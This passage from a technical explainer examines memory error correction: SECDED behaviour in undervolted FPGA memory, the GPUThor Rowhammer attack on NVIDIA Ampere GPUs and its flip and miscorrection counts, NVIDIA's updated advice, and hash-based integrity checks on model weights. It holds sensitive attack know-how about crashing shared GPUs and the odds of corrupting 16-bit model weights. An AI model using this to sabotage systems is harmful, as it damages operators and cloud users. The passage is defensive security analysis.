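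At 0.54 V, the lowest voltage at which the VC707 board worked, about 0.06% of the bits were wrong. SECDED could correct more than 90% of the faults and detect a further 7%, but might miss the remaining 3% or less. If the faults were independent, about 96% would be alone in their word, so the observed faults were a little more clustered.

They were less clustered than expected from the cell-by-cell fault maps described earlier, in which rows with faults typically had two faults. Joining several blocks into 64-bit words may place neighbouring cells in different words, although the paper does not discuss this.

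As the voltage fell and faults accumulated, words with one wrong bit appeared first, then words with two, and then words with more. Salami and colleagues suggest using this order as a warning system, in which an operator lowers the voltage until the hardware reports its first uncorrectable error.

They also ran a digit classifier on the VC707. It misclassified 2.56% of the images without memory faults and 6.15% at 0.54 V. Error correction reduced the latter to 3.12%. The correction circuits used 13 milliwatts, so lowering the voltage from 0.61 V to 0.54 V saved 32% of the memory's power instead of 36%.

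SECDED worked well here partly because the board crashed before faults became dense enough to overwhelm it. A low average error rate does not guarantee that SECDED will work, because errors can cluster within words, as they did in the undervolted DDR3L modules.

### GPUThor

The first Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory produced flips so sparse that SECDED could repair them. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published GPUThor, which produces far more flips. Earlier GPU attacks activated the rows beside the victim row about as often as the decoy rows used to evade the memory's built-in defence. GPUThor concentrates on the rows beside the victim, activating them almost 6.6 times as often as the group's first GPU attack did.

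The team hammered four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards for 24 hours per bank, with error correction off. The flip density and the number expected by chance in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Card | Memory tested | Flips per gigabyte | Flips per million bits | Words with two flips | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 512 MB | 114,488 | 13.3 | 53 | 48 |
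| RTX A5000 | 256 MB | 377,552 | 44.0 | 306 | 263 |
| RTX A4500 | 256 MB | 75,024 | 8.7 | 15 | 10 |
| RTX A4000 | 256 MB | 72,768 | 8.5 | 13 | 10 |

The A6000's flip density was about 110 times the average that Hu and colleagues found in their survey of the same model, so the low densities measured earlier were due more to the hammering than to the memory. The A5000 was slightly more vulnerable than the DDR4 server on which Abumandour and colleagues ran CoarseHammer.

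The number of double flips expected by chance depends on the word size, which NVIDIA does not disclose. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they saw that 8 check bits protect each 128 bits of data. A 128-bit word contains about four times as many pairs of bits as a 64-bit word, and a gigabyte holds half as many words of that size, so about twice as many words should have two flips as with 64-bit words.

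If flips were independent, at the A5000's flip density about 520 of a gigabyte's 134 million 64-bit words would contain two flips, as would about 1,050 of its 67 million 128-bit words. The tests covered only a quarter of a gigabyte on that card, so the expected number of 128-bit words with two flips was 263, and the team found 306.

The team found 387 double flips across all four cards, compared with about 330 expected by chance. Chance therefore explains most of them, and the flips cluster only slightly within words. The A5000 also had two words with three flips, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance.

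### Hammering with correction on

Correction was off during these tests, so the counts show the errors SECDED would have had to handle. Some reports, including The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), present the 387 double and two triple flips as results with correction on. The team could switch correction on only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the setting.

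Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on the A6000 and got 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, plus one silent miscorrection. In the miscorrection, three bits flipped within one 16-byte word, and the controller flipped a fourth bit and recorded the error as corrected.

The card had more uncorrectable errors with correction on than the 53 double flips found with it off, and it is unclear why. The earlier count did not include flips in the check bits, but these would add only about an eighth to it.

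The inferred layout uses eight check bits for 128 bits of data, but eight check bits can provide full SECDED protection for at most 120. Either the real layout is slightly different, or the code treats a few two-bit errors as single-bit ones, and these can also pass silently.

A detected error on these cards stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour. Assuming that a cloud machine takes 0.3 hours to recover, they estimate that an attacker could keep the machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day.

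However, the hardware does not stop immediately, and programs on the GPU could still read the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds. The controller also sometimes changed more bits while trying to repair a double flip, so the 94 errors left between 2 and 13 wrong bits each.

After a detected error, the GPU retires the affected row at its next reset and replaces it with a spare, so the attacker can no longer use the flippable cells in that row. Each bank has only eight spares, and the A6000 ran out of them in one bank within 18 hours. The GPU does not retire a row after a silent miscorrection.

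### No corrupted weights so far

Lin and colleagues disabled the GPU and, in a separate attack, took control of the host computer, but they did not corrupt a model's weights with error correction on. SECDED would not detect an attacker using control of the host to overwrite weights, because the controller calculates new check bits for whatever data a program writes.

Changing weights through Rowhammer alone would be much harder. The A6000's four banks had 57,247 flips with error correction off, but with it on, the team found only one word in the same amount of memory where flips passed silently. An attacker would have to get the right part of a model into that word and accept all four changed bits, so no attack that needs a list of particular bits could work under those conditions.

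An attack on a 16-bit floating-point model is less far-fetched, because one flip in a top exponent bit can ruin the model. Sixteen bytes can hold eight 16-bit weights. Four flips at random positions in those bytes would have about a 23% chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit, though the bit would also have to change from 0 to 1 to do that damage. In an 8-bit integer model, the same four flips would usually do little damage unless they hit a scale or a high-precision tensor.

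Rowhammer has also defeated error correction outside GPUs. Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks on DDR3 and DDR4 modules with SECDED, and on DDR5 chips with a built-in correction code.

### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of correction

After the first GPU attack, NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence. In its July 2025 notice, it cited the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). That finding was true of the attacks known at the time.

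NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, the company still recommends turning on error correction but says it "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". NVIDIA also advises operators to restrict the GPU's access to the host's memory, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs between users. It recommends its data-centre products for systems that need more assurance.

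Restricting access to the host's memory protects the host but not the weights in the GPU's own memory. The advice about sharing GPUs matters more to a model's owner, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU.

Monitoring should help too, since an attack that relies on a rare triple flip will probably also cause many single and double errors. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. Ordinary users can also read this counter, so an attacker can use it to see when a flip has occurred, even though the hardware repaired it.

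Error correction reduces speed and usable memory, which gives some owners a reason to leave it off. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report that it slows machine-learning inference on an A6000 by up to 10%. The check bits also take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of that card's 48 GB.

Chipkill, a stronger code designed in the 1990s for server memory, can correct the errors from an entire failed chip. But stronger codes need more check bits and memory traffic, and Lin and colleagues expect the overhead on GPUs to be significant.

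### Memory that has not flipped

GPUThor produced no flips on several other GPUs that Lin and colleagues rented, including the A10, which combines GDDR6 memory with a processor from the same family as the vulnerable cards. They also found none on GDDR6 cards from the newer Ada generation, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X or an A30 with HBM2. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA saw no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e either.

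Lin and colleagues tested about 1 GB on each of these GPUs, using patterns developed for the vulnerable cards. They say the other memories may have a different built-in defence that needs a different pattern, or may not be vulnerable to Rowhammer. The A6000 also looked nearly safe until a better pattern appeared, which is a reason for caution.

The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper's lists of tested cards include none with GDDR7, HBM3 or later versions of HBM. The lists therefore omit the memory in the GPUs that run most large models. Lin and colleagues note in their earlier paper that NVIDIA uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only in server GPUs, but uses GDDR in both consumer and server products.

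HBM3 and GDDR7 chips can have their own correction circuits in addition to the system's. The on-chip circuits would repair isolated flips in use and hide them from a test, but Lin and colleagues expect that several flips in one word could still get through. Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a detected error to the program that used the bad data, which makes it harder to crash other users' work. Confining errors this way would not stop silent miscorrections, which remain possible because these GPUs still use codes of SECDED strength.

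### Checking the weights themselves

An integrity check can detect changes that SECDED misses. When a model loads, the operator computes a short fingerprint of its weights, such as a cryptographic hash, and stores it somewhere safe. Recomputing the fingerprint later reveals changes however many bits are wrong, although a 64-bit fingerprint would miss random corruption about once in 2⁶⁴ cases.

Weights are well suited to this check because, unlike most of a program's data, they stay the same while the model runs. The check can't identify which bit to correct, but the operator can reload the weights from the original file.

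The check has to read the copy in memory, not the file on disk, and it should also cover the biases, normalisation weights and scales. For a language model that uses all its weights for every token, one full check needs about as much memory traffic as generating one token for a single user. An operator could therefore run a check every few seconds with little slowdown, although the model might give wrong answers between a flip and the next check.

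Memory hardware would close that gap if it stored a code with the data and checked the code when a program reads the data. Lin and colleagues name this kind of integrity protection as a way to detect Rowhammer corruption and prevent their attacks. Intel's SGX, described earlier, protects its memory this way.

Integrity checks don't suit memory that an operator deliberately runs below Vmin. Every fingerprint would fail, including those of networks trained to tolerate the errors, and reloading the weights would put them back into the same weak cells. A check on stored weights also can't detect the timing faults that undervolting causes in arithmetic circuits, because the weights in memory are still correct.
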